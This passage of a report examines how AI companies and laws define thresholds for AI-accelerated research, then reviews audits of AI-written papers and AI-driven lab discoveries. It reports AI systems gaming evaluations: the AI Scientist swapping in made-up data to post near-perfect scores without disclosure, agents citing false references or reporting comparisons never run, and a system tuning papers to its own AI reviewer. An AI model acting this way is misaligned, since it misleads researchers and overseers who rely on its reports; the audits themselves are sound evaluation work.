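| Anthropic, February 2026 | 2 | Average for 2018–2024 | A model could do it |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 2 | Pace expected without AI help | Observed or expected |
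| Anthropic, since July 2026 | 2 | The same, and the best sustained pace without AI help | Observed or expected |
| OpenAI High | None given; perhaps 1.3 to 2 | 2024 | Help worth one assistant per researcher |
| OpenAI Critical | 5 | 2024 | Sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind acceleration | None given | Historical rates | Already happened |

The range for OpenAI High is a rough conversion. It assumes the assistant is as useful as a second researcher, which doubles research labour. The pace of research would then double if it depended only on labour, and rise by about 26% in Ho and Whitfill's middle case. The table leaves out the tests of full replacement, which have no acceleration factor.

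### One company, different verdicts

A hypothetical company, Larkfield, improved its models ninefold a year from 2018 to 2024. It then bought many more chips and, with little help from AI, improved its models 27-fold a year over three generations. That growth in chips has since ended, and without AI Larkfield would expect to return to ninefold gains. But with AI doing much of the research, its models improved 81-fold in the past year. This is double the 2018–2024 pace, because an 81-fold gain equals two successive ninefold gains, and Larkfield expects the pace to keep rising.

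Larkfield meets Anthropic's February test because it has made two years of 2018–2024 progress in one. It also meets the April test, since its 81-fold gain is double the pace it would expect without AI. But it fails the acceleration test now in force, because its pace is only a third faster than in its best earlier period. It would need a 729-fold gain to double that earlier pace.

Larkfield is also far from OpenAI's Critical level. A generation of models that took 20 weeks in 2024 now takes ten, and would have to take four to reach Critical. Five times the 2024 pace would be a gain of about 59,000-fold a year. But Larkfield has very probably reached High, because AI that doubles the pace of progress is probably worth at least as much as doubling the research staff. It has probably also reached Google DeepMind's acceleration level, if doubling counts as "substantially".

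So OpenAI's rules would require Larkfield to tighten its security, while the acceleration test in force at Anthropic would require nothing yet.

Suppose instead that the supply of chips is still growing, and Larkfield would have improved 27-fold in the past year even without AI. Its pace is then only a third higher than expected, so it fails the April test as well. Its models and actual progress are the same as before, and the result differs only because of the new assumption about how much it would have improved without AI.

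### "Could", "has" and "because of AI"

Larkfield's progress had already happened. A threshold based on what AI could do gives earlier warning, but someone has to predict how a model would affect a whole company. If the threshold instead depends on what AI has done, records can show whether it has been crossed, but by then the faster progress has already produced new models. OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" both cover the two possibilities.

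Anthropic has already relied on the word "expect" to declare the threshold met. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company did so in a November filing for its share offering, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The filing did not specify which models, how much acceleration the company expected, or when. Outsiders have been better able to examine the observed progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on private company data and found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

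A fixed baseline such as 2018–2024 is easy to state, but a company might double that pace just by buying more chips. Anthropic's current baseline excludes such growth, but it requires an estimate of how the company would have done without AI. Anthropic requires only that automation *plausibly* explain a *substantial* part of the doubling. It gives no minimum share, so two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the company had met the threshold.

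### What laws and codes require

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from July 2025, offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Automated AI R&D is not one of the four, but the code lists it among the model capabilities that companies should consider when they look for risks. The code's description of loss of control also mentions AI that creates or improves other AI by itself. Signatories define their own levels of risk, so the code doesn't specify how much AI must speed up research to reach a threshold.

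California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is binding but leaves the thresholds to the companies. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. A fivefold speedup in a company's AI research would not meet this definition by itself. The law does cover AI R&D indirectly, because the framework must also address catastrophic risks from models that a developer uses internally.

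Some American companies made proposals in 2026 that deal more directly with the pace of research. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, has a section on recursive self-improvement and calls for common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. In October, Anthropic suggested that policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to address how quickly development proceeds. The company intends to publish a framework on this in January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which argues that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

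Common measurements would be especially useful here, because a regulator that asked three companies whether they had doubled their pace would currently get answers based on three different baselines.

### Who can change the wording

Each company can rewrite its own threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and list the changes. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, notes that the older policy also allowed the company to revise its key commitments, though many people took it to be binding.

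If a large developer makes a material change to the framework that SB 53 requires, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in a separate document, so this duty may not apply to the policy that contains its AI R&D threshold.

Anthropic reworded the AI R&D threshold twice in the five months after February 2026, and the July change made it harder to meet. The wording matters because once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any risk report whose public version omits important information. Before then, a review is required only if the Trust asks for one, and Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report. Anthropic still gave METR access to the private version.

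A company could use this freedom to keep moving the threshold out of reach. Anthropic's record so far doesn't fit that pattern well, since it declared the threshold met four months after making it harder to meet. Anthropic explains that the idea has "proven difficult to operationalize", and the Larkfield example suggests why. But a company that finds its threshold hard to define has an honest reason to revise it at the same time as it has a commercial one, and an outsider would struggle to tell which reason led to the revision.

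## Papers written by AI systems and what reviewers and auditors found

Applying any company's threshold requires evidence of what a model can do. The most visible evidence so far is finished papers, and a few written by AI systems have satisfied reviewers. But auditors who compared such papers with their code or with earlier literature found copied ideas, invented numbers and undisclosed changes to the data.

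### How the AI Scientist produces a paper

The best-known of these systems is the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI developed with university researchers. It works only on machine learning, where every experiment runs on a computer. The 2024 version needed a person to write a working program, called a "template", for it to modify. A later version writes its own code from scratch. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in the journal Nature, describes both versions.

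A person gives the later version a broad theme. A language model then drafts proposals, each with a problem, a method and an expected result. The system searches academic databases and drops proposals that look too much like existing work.

The system runs its experiments in four stages. It gets a simple version working, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and then removes parts of the method one at a time to see which matter. Within each stage it searches a tree in which each node is an experiment with its own plan, code and results. If the code crashes, the system can try to repair it in a new branch. If the code runs, a model that can read images checks the graphs for faults such as missing labels. Another model picks the most promising experiments to develop further, based on their scores, how the training went and the quality of the graphs. The best experiment in one stage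 becomes the starting point for the next.

One project in the Nature article was about image classifiers that rely on an easy clue, such as color, and ignore the object's shape. The proposed remedy was to suppress the features that a network learns fastest. The system built a set of handwritten digits with misleading colors and tuned the strength of the suppression. It also fixed a crash, added two sets of photographs, and rebalanced the digits so that every combination of color and digit appeared. It then varied parts of the method, such as the length of the warm-up period.

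The system writes the paper from its notes on the experiments and searches for literature to cite. An "Automated Reviewer" then uses a language model to write five reviews, combines them into one, and recommends acceptance or rejection. The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

### Three submissions to a workshop

In 2025, with the organizers' consent, the developers submitted three papers written by the AI Scientist for human review at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop was about the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that had not worked. Its referees reviewed 43 papers, including these three. They knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones.

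One of the three papers, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the average threshold for acceptance, and the organizers said they would very probably have accepted it. The other two did not reach the threshold. The developers had decided beforehand to withdraw all three regardless of the outcome, so none was formally accepted. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The developers' own researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

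People did not edit the papers, but they sifted the system's output at every stage and chose papers that fitted the theme, were correctly formatted, and had code that ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea. Lu and colleagues point out that without this sifting the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others and at a greater total cost. But checking that the code implements the idea is part of validating a result, and here people did it. One in three is therefore the success rate of papers that people had already checked, and the sample is very small. If each paper had only a one-in-five chance of passing review, at least one of three would still pass about half the time.

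A preprint with the same title by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) calls this the first time a fully AI-generated paper passed peer review. The Nature version more cautiously calls it an example of such a paper passing. Other systems have had papers accepted with more human help. Zochi, for instance, had one accepted at the main 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, but people had to verify its output at three points.

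The Nature article also reports that the Automated Reviewer gave the AI Scientist's papers higher scores when the system used newer models and when it could run more experiments. With the most recent models tested (from 2025), the average paper scored close to borderline for acceptance at a workshop. The upward trend is plausible, but the evidence for it depends on how well the Automated Reviewer judges papers.

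### A referee with the opposite bias

The developers tested the Automated Reviewer on papers that ICLR had already accepted or rejected. They compared its results with those of a 2021 experiment at another large conference, NeurIPS, in which two separate committees judged the same submissions.

| Judge | Share of rejected papers it accepted | Share of accepted papers it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, 2021 | 17% | 52% |
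| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 52% | 17% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the Automated Reviewer is about as good as people, largely because the two had the same balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on accepted and on rejected papers). The human committee scored 66%, and so did the Automated Reviewer on papers from 2025, which it could not have seen in training. They acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the papers came from different conferences. The two also made opposite mistakes. The human committee was strict and turned down many good papers, whereas the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that a conference had rejected. Accepting weak papers is the more worrying mistake in a test of whether machine-written papers are any good.

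The human figures also show that one acceptance is weak evidence, since the other committee would have rejected about half the papers that one committee accepted.

### Ideas that were not new

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, independently tested the template version using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave it a template and two starting ideas, and asked it to find ways for recommendation software to use less energy. It came up with ten more ideas and labeled all 12 as novel. One of the 12 was micro-batching, a well-known way of training on small groups of examples. Another was one of the starting ideas, "e-fold cross-validation", although the database that the system searches contained papers on it under exactly that name. The researchers attributed the mistakes to a search that matched keywords without understanding the literature.

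Keyword matching fails when a model describes an old method in new words. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) looked for such cases in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*. They asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-written research documents, assume that each was copied, and search for the source. Ten were papers that Sakana had showcased. The other 40 were proposals from a method whose ideas experts in an earlier study had judged more novel than human ones. The experts gave a document 5 points if its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and 4 if much of it combined two or three. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed.

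Those authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. Including the cases where the authors could not be reached raises the share to 36%. Three of Sakana's ten showcase papers were among the confirmed cases. In one proposal, every part of the method matched a published paper on measuring a language model's uncertainty, but the terms were different. For example, the proposal called a weighted adjacency matrix a "resonance graph". Reviewers in the earlier study had not noticed the match.

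The experts were looking for copying, which may have made them too ready to find it. In four cases the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the score by two points or more, though the 24% figure already accounts for this. More importantly, nobody searched human-written proposals in the same way, so the study cannot show that AI copies more than people do. It does show that an expert's impression of novelty is unreliable unless the expert has searched for earlier work.

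Software does not reliably detect disguised plagiarism. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the content of 480 real papers as new proposals, then tested whether language models could detect the copying. Given a proposal and its source side by side, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized the copying 89% of the time. When they had to find the source through an academic search engine, their success rates fell to 69% and 51%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 proposals it checked. The hard part is therefore finding the right paper to compare with, and the AI Scientist's novelty check depends on that step.

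### Errors inside the experiments

Beel and colleagues found that five of the 12 ideas never became working experiments, because the system could not fix its own coding errors. The other seven became manuscripts. Four of the seven contained wrong or invented numbers, and one had the placeholder "Conclusions Here" instead of conclusions. One paper presented an energy-saving method that cut training time from 116 seconds to 115 while using more memory. The e-fold experiment was supposed to compare four settings but used the same one throughout.

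The system's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts but missed the most serious faults. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four that human referees had accepted. This older reviewer was far too strict, whereas the one in the Nature article is too lenient, and neither bias would be obvious from the reviews alone.

The evaluation covered one small dataset, one template and one research area, and it used GPT-4o, which is now very old. The figures of about $6 and three and a half hours of human work per manuscript have probably held up best. Even in 2025, producing a plausible paper took much less money and work than checking one.

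*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports a more controlled test of two systems, the template-free AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory. Luo and colleagues invented a task that neither system could have seen in training. A hidden rule decides whether a row of colored shapes is accepted or rejected, and the system has to develop a method for predicting the answer. The researchers then looked for four kinds of bad practice.

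Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets to test on. The AI Scientist took 47% of its choices from the easiest group when it could see the best previous scores, compared with 18% when it could not. Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list in 82% of its runs.

To check whether the AI Scientist looked at the test answers, researchers secretly made 20% or 30% of them wrong, so an honest method could hardly score above 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of 20 runs. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, rather than looking at the answers. The resulting papers did not always mention the replacement.

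Agent Laboratory's choice of measure depended on which one the instructions listed first, and the AI Scientist sometimes substituted its own measures. Neither system showed signs of deliberately reporting only flattering measures.

**Choosing methods by their test results.** Both systems did badly here. Researchers normally choose their method first and use the test data only once, at the end, because choosing by test results rewards luck. Suppose 20 methods all have a true accuracy of 80%. On a test of 1,000 examples, the luckiest will score about 82%, and a paper that reports only that method will claim an improvement that doesn't exist.

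To test whether the systems chose between versions of a project by their test scores, the researchers took five versions and swapped their test scores so that the version with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist never chose that version before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory chose it 1% of the time before the swap and 10% afterwards.

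None of these faults requires an intention to deceive. Luo and colleagues trace the last one to system designs that give test results to the component that chooses what to pursue. Developers could fix that fairly easily, but until they do, a referee who reads only the finished paper has almost no chance of noticing the fault.

### Reading the code as well as the paper

Luo and colleagues tested how well a language model could identify projects with bad research practices. For each kind of bad practice, they collected 200 projects, half of which contained it, in some cases because the researchers had planted it. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the code and full process logs. The same model judged the same projects both times, so the improvement must come from the extra material. Even with that material,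 it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, made a similar comparison with newer models. Their setup, ResearchArena, gives a general-purpose coding agent a field of computer science and short guidelines, and leaves the rest to the agent. Three agents each wrote three papers per field in 13 fields, for a total of 117. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reads only the text, scored each paper out of ten. The three agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the code and logs. Finally, two of the human researchers checked each paper against its files.

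| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from text alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that did not match their files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

Judged on their text alone, Claude Code's papers looked about as good as the average human submission to ICLR 2025, which would have scored 5.42. When the review also covered the code and logs, almost all the papers fell below the acceptance threshold. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

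Access to the files may not explain the whole drop, since the Stanford system and the three agents may differ in strictness anyway. The human check is more convincing because whether a number in a paper matches the output file doesn't depend on how strict the reviewer is. It also shows how much agents differ. Codex rarely made anything up, but often called its work a pilot study and ran few experiments. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, spent the least time on them, and sometimes reported comparisons it had never run.

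ResearchArena cost about $9 a paper and gave the agents little help, so the results show what they did by default. More computing power alone did not improve Codex's papers when it repeated part of the work on faster chips.

All this checking depends on developers releasing the files. In an August 2026 survey of 24 systems, Ding and colleagues found that developers had released code for 20, but logs of a run or its random seeds (the starting numbers needed to repeat it exactly) for only nine. With code but no logs, an outsider can rerun the winning experiment but can't find out how many others failed before it. Ding and colleagues call the difference between what the systems produce and what anyone can check the "verification gap". The survey's two coders agreed more often on what had been released than on how autonomous the systems were, so the release counts are more reliable than the autonomy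 levels.

### ScientistTwo and its AI referees

The strongest claims for a paper-writing system come from Google. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave their system 107 problems from papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences, along with the original code. For each problem, ScientistTwo looks for weaknesses in the published method and proposes fixes. It tests the most original proposals on part of the benchmark, then runs the promising ones on all of it. Finally, it refines the best method and writes a paper.

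It then puts the draft through a simulated peer review, in which an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer criticizes it and other agents run more experiments to answer the criticism and revise the text. This continues until ScholarPeer scores the draft at least 8 out of 10 or the permitted rounds run out. Another agent can send the whole project back for a better method.

ScientistTwo beat the published method on 86 of the 107 problems, or 80%. The average improvement was 25%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few large gains account for much of the average. ScholarPeer accepted 92% of the resulting papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which was not used in writing them, accepted 72%.

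The 92% is not much use as evidence, because ScientistTwo revised its papers to satisfy the same reviewer that then graded them. Nam and colleagues acknowledge this and put more weight on the Stanford result. Their own figures for 49 of the papers show what the revisions achieved:

| Rounds of review and revision | Accepted by ScholarPeer | Accepted by the Stanford reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 49% |
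| 1 | 80% | 73% |
| 2 | 94% | 69% |

Both reviewers approved more papers after the first round, so it probably did improve the papers. After the second, ScholarPeer's approvals rose again, while the Stanford reviewer approved two fewer papers. That drop is too small to mean much by itself, but it is consistent with a system that has started to learn what ScholarPeer favors.

The Stanford reviewer is also a poor judge of papers. In the ResearchArena study, it accepted 76% of papers that human referees at ICLR had accepted, but also 52% of those they had rejected. It accepted 72% of ScientistTwo's papers, which is encouraging because it is near the top of that narrow range. The comparison is rough, since Zhang and colleagues had to infer verdicts from the wording of the reviews. But ScientistTwo wrote papers only when it had beaten the published method, and the accepted papers amount to 58%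 of all 107 problems. More importantly, the reviewer is given only the text, and the ResearchArena papers show how misleading text can be.

Nam and colleagues checked some papers against the files. In a sample of 50, rerunning the code reproduced every reported score. The method description matched the code in only 39 papers at first, but in all 49 that remained after repair agents had worked on them. This is far better than the ResearchArena agents' record. However, ScientistTwo compares its methods on the full benchmark and then reports the best one's results on that same benchmark, so the checks do not rule out the problem of picking winners by their test results. The median gain was 7.7%, and some of the smaller improvements could be luck.

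For a threshold on AI R&D, the programs matter more than the papers, because a company that wants to train models faster needs methods that work, even if reviewers would object to how they are written up. If outside researchers ran the 86 programs on fresh data and most of the gains held up, that would be strong evidence that AI can improve published methods without help. It would be weaker evidence that AI can choose what to work on, because people supplied the problems.

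Other studies rely on AI referees even more heavily. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, had three language models grade 75 papers from five systems, and the papers from FARS, a commercial system, scored highest. But all the systems worked from research proposals that the company behind FARS published, which may have given FARS an advantage. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions within a given area and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop, but rated their novelty low. Nobody had compared those reviewers' ratings with human decisions.

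### What acceptance is worth

Human referees accept a paper when they find it clear, plausible and interesting enough for the venue, usually without rerunning the experiments. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence that the results are valid, and it is weaker for an AI system's paper than for a person's. Scientists risk their careers if they invent results, and they usually take weeks to produce a paper. An AI system can produce many papers in that time, and whoever runs it can submit only those that look best.

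Acceptance is also weak evidence of novelty because, as Gupta and Pruthi found, reviewers who are not searching for a source tend not to find one. A workshop on negative results can also accept a paper for reporting that a modest idea failed. Such work can be honest and useful, but it provides little evidence about whether the system could find an idea that works.

Rejection is also weak evidence about a system's research capability. A conference may turn down a paper because the result is small or the writing is poor, and neither fault would stop a system from speeding up a company's research. The low scores in the audits are partly due to weak models and little elicitation, so a developer could not safely use them to argue that a current model is below a threshold.

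Sakana's developers accept much of the criticism. The Nature article cites none of the three audits from 2025, but Lu and colleagues describe many of the same faults, including naive ideas, incorrect implementations, and inaccurate citations. They say that the AI Scientist does not yet meet the standard of leading conferences, or even consistently that of workshops. They mainly reply that machine-learning systems with obvious flaws often become surprisingly good within a few years, as models improve and computing power grows. Much of this improvement has already happened with coding errors, as ScientistTwo's reproducible results suggest. Better models do not by themselves fix a reviewer that accepts half of all rejected papers, or a system that chooses which results to report by their test performance. Lu and colleagues also warn that overconfident errors could persist and reduce trust in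 such systems' output.

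## Discoveries in biology, chemistry and other experimental sciences

In the experimental sciences, a physical measurement can verify a result, and it is not affected by good writing, which can mislead a reviewer. Ding and colleagues consider such measurements much stronger evidence than a model's opinion of its own work. They cite ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones. But a measurement does not show whether a result is new or how much of the work people did, and someone still has to interpret the measurement correctly.

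### Coscientist and known reactions

Coscientist, which Daniil Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described in 2023, was one of the first language-model agents to control chemistry equipment. It used GPT-4 to search the web, read device manuals and write code. In the main demonstration, people supplied a set of chemicals and asked it to carry out two well-known types of reaction. Coscientist chose which ones to use, worked out the amounts and wrote a program for a liquid-handling robot. When the program used a wrong command for a heating device, the agent consulted the manual and corrected the command. People moved the plates between machines. Chemical analysis detected the expected product of each reaction.

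The result was valid but not new, and Boiko's group did not present the reactions as discoveries. Chemists had used both types of reaction for decades, and GPT-4's training data surely included them. The demonstration was evidence that a model could plan and run an experiment, which was impressive in 2023, but it showed little about whether the model could discover anything new.

### The A-Lab dispute

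The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In November 2023, Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted.

People chose the A-Lab's targets from databases of compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. The lab's software chose the recipes, using models trained on published syntheses. If a recipe produced too little of the target, another algorithm used the result to propose another recipe. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and recorded how the products scattered X-rays. Software then identified the products, so the lab could repeat the process without a chemist interpreting the results.

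The dispute was mostly about that last step. X-rays passing through a powdered crystal produce a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. To identify a compound, a chemist calculates the pattern for a proposed structure, adjusts the structure's details until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as well as possible, and judges whether the fit is good enough. Different structures can have similar patterns, and leftover ingredients add their own peaks. A fitting program can therefore return an answer even when the right structure is not among those it tested.

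Leslie Schoop of Princeton University, Robert Palgrave of University College London and colleagues examined the X-ray data for 43 products, slightly more than the headline count, and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The software had misidentified most of the products, often based on poor fits, and the few it had identified correctly were already known.

Many of the errors involved disorder. A calculation may predict a compound in which two metals occupy separate positions in a regular order, when chemists already know a compound in which the same metals are scattered at random over those positions. The ordered version should produce extra X-ray peaks, so if they are missing, the sample is probably the known compound. The predictions that supplied the A-Lab's targets assumed perfect order, so its software searched for the ordered version. Adam had made a similar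 error about the gene BCY1 because its model left out the more likely explanation.

Ceder accepted that a person could fit the X-ray data better, and replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a reasonable defense of the robotics, since the A-Lab planned and carried out many syntheses with little help. It does not support the count of new materials, which depended entirely on the identifications. Every case included a physical test, but verification also depended on the software that interpreted the results, and that software was unreliable.

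### A hypothesis already spread across earlier papers

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, proposes hypotheses for people to test. Several agents built on Google's Gemini model draft ideas, criticize them, and rank them in a tournament. Its best-known success was on a question from José Penadés's group at Imperial College London, which had spent about ten years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. The group had found, but not yet published, that this DNA acquires "tails" from a range of viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers gave the co-scientist the question and some background, and two days later its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding.

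This was an informal test on a held-out discovery, a real finding that the model could not have seen in training. Penadés's experiments had already confirmed the answer, but its novelty is less clear. New Scientist reported that the background material included a 2023 paper from the same group, which had already shown that the DNA takes tails from viruses. The researchers then thought it could take them only from viruses infecting the same cell, and the missing step was that it could also pick up tails outside the cell. Penadés agreed that all the pieces had been published separately and that the system had put them together.

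Combining them was still useful, because the experts who knew the 2023 paper best had not immediately done so. The system may have made the connection because it overlooked a restriction that the researchers had taken for granted. But the researchers had also chosen the question and supplied the most relevant paper, which made the system's search far easier than theirs had been. This was also a single case, and a fair estimate of the system's ability would need many such questions, including some where the background did not point towards the answer.

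### Robin and the drug that was already in use

Robin, an AI system that the non-profit FutureHouse presented in May 2025, used laboratory results to decide what to do next. People chose the disease, the "dry" form of age-related macular degeneration, which gradually destroys central vision. Robin drew on the literature to propose helping cells at the back of the eye clear away waste, suggested a laboratory test for this, and listed drugs to try. People ran the tests on cultured cells. Robin analyzed the data, and one of the drugs, a ROCK inhibitor, looked promising. Robin then proposed an experiment to find out how this drug worked and a second round of drugs to test. The best of these was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma.

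FutureHouse claimed that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. This claim of novelty is narrow, because researchers had been studying ROCK inhibitors, the class of drugs that includes ripasudil, in eye disease for years. In 2015 Souska Zandi and colleagues found that blocking one of the ROCK enzymes in the eyes of mice reduced abnormal blood-vessel growth, a feature of the "wet" form of the disease. FutureHouse's proposal involved a different mechanism and the dry form, but it was not the first to connect ROCK inhibitors with macular degeneration.

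The laboratory tests are good evidence that ripasudil makes cultured cells clear more waste, but weak evidence that it would help patients, since many drugs that work in a dish fail in people. Robin's more significant achievement was probably using one set of results to plan the next experiment, although people did all the physical work.

### Kosmos and the trouble with interpretation

Edison Scientific, FutureHouse's commercial spin-off, introduced Kosmos in November 2025. Kosmos takes the analysis further but does no laboratory work. People give it a dataset and a research goal. It then spends up to 12 hours reading papers, writing analysis code and deciding which leads to follow, before producing a report that links each statement to code or a source.

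Its developers had scientists check 102 statements from its reports. The scientists judged 79.4% of them accurate, but the rate depended heavily on the type of statement:

| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Summary of the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining several findings | 57.9% |

The lowest figure matters most for research, because a discovery usually depends on what someone concludes from the analysis. It is also the least certain. The percentages are consistent with 11 accurate interpretations out of 19, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths.

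The developers also presented seven discoveries made with scientists who had supplied data. Three matched findings that people had already made but Kosmos had no access to, and the developers described the other four as new. The three matches are better evidence of validity because somebody had reached the same answer independently. The four new ones are potentially more valuable, but a reader has to rely more on Kosmos's interpretation of the data, where it made the most mistakes.

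### Experiments on real people

The full research cycle is easier to automate in psychology, because software can recruit participants, run an experiment online and collect the answers without a robot. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system that does this to study how people choose between two products when several experts of differing reliability have rated each one.

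People gave AutoCog the task, the range of experiments it could run, the form its theories had to take, and two existing theories to start from. Language-model agents then designed an experiment where the two theories predicted different choices. The system ran the experiment on paid participants and compared their choices with both predictions. One agent diagnosed what the weaker theory had got wrong, another revised or replaced it, and the next cycle tested the new pair.

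A language model is trained on plenty of psychology text, so it might just reproduce textbook theories. To check, the researchers first ran AutoCog on simulated participants who followed odd rules, such as always alternating between the options. AutoCog identified several of these rules within five cycles and needed up to 20 for the most unusual. This is good evidence that the data influenced its theories.

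In its first run on people, AutoCog carried out ten studies with 250 participants. Its best theory predicted the share of people who would choose an option, and the typical error fell from roughly 30 percentage points to 10. According to the winning theory, people exaggerate or downplay the differences in reliability between experts, to a degree that varies from person to person. The theory also beat the standard theories on data from an older study that AutoCog had not used.

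Two other projects had already reached an equivalent theory. Their models became public after the training cutoff of AutoCog's language model, so Jagadish and colleagues reasonably think the language model did not copy them. But Jagadish and a teammate had worked on one of those projects, so the people who set the limits of the search already knew that it could reach a good answer.

A second run, with ratings on a scale instead of yes or no, produced the less familiar theory that an extra point matters more when ratings are low than when they are high. The researchers registered their predictions and analysis in advance, then tested the predictions on new participants. When one product had a one-point advantage at the low end of the scale and the other had a one-point advantage at the high end, people chose the first 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they treated all points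 alike. Another prediction, that the same pattern of ratings would have less effect when all the ratings were higher, received only weak support. The share choosing the expected product fell from 77.4% to 74.5%, a drop that narrowly passed the conventional 5% significance test.

Jagadish and colleagues call the effect new because none of the three standard theories for this task predicts it. They also acknowledge that it echoes prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of decisions, in which each additional gain matters less than the one before. AutoCog seems to have found another setting where this idea applies. It also ended the run with a rival theory that fitted the data about equally well, in which people only consider whether each rating is good enough. The follow-up compared the winning theory with the three standard theories but not with this rival, so it provides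 stronger evidence for the effect than for the explanation.

In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) found a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses in another system, Auto-Psych. It ran live experiments on which coin-flip sequences look random to people and how people work out which object a speaker means. People chose these subjects, supplied starting theories from the literature, and provided strict templates for the experiments. For the question about speakers, the researchers tested the best theory from each of three runs in a preregistered study with 1,108 participants. Two of the three predicted participants' choices significantly better than the best starting theory.

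The best theory had 17 adjustable parameters, whereas the starting theories had at most seven. Removing parts of it showed that some were unnecessary but that much of the added complexity improved its predictions. Prystawski and colleagues concede that such a theory may predict behavior well without explaining it in a way that satisfies psychologists. The system improved prediction because that was what the verifier measured.

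### Proteins that had to bind

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reports laboratory tests of proteins designed by a general-purpose model, GPT-6.2. The main task was to design small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein, a common first step in making a drug. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes by reasoning and writing code. Specialized biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequence of each protein and selected the candidates to test. OpenAI worked with a protein company, Onava, on the experiments.

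A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), gives the detailed results. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes an earlier project at Anthropic that can be compared with them.

| What the model designed | Tested | Bound the target | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
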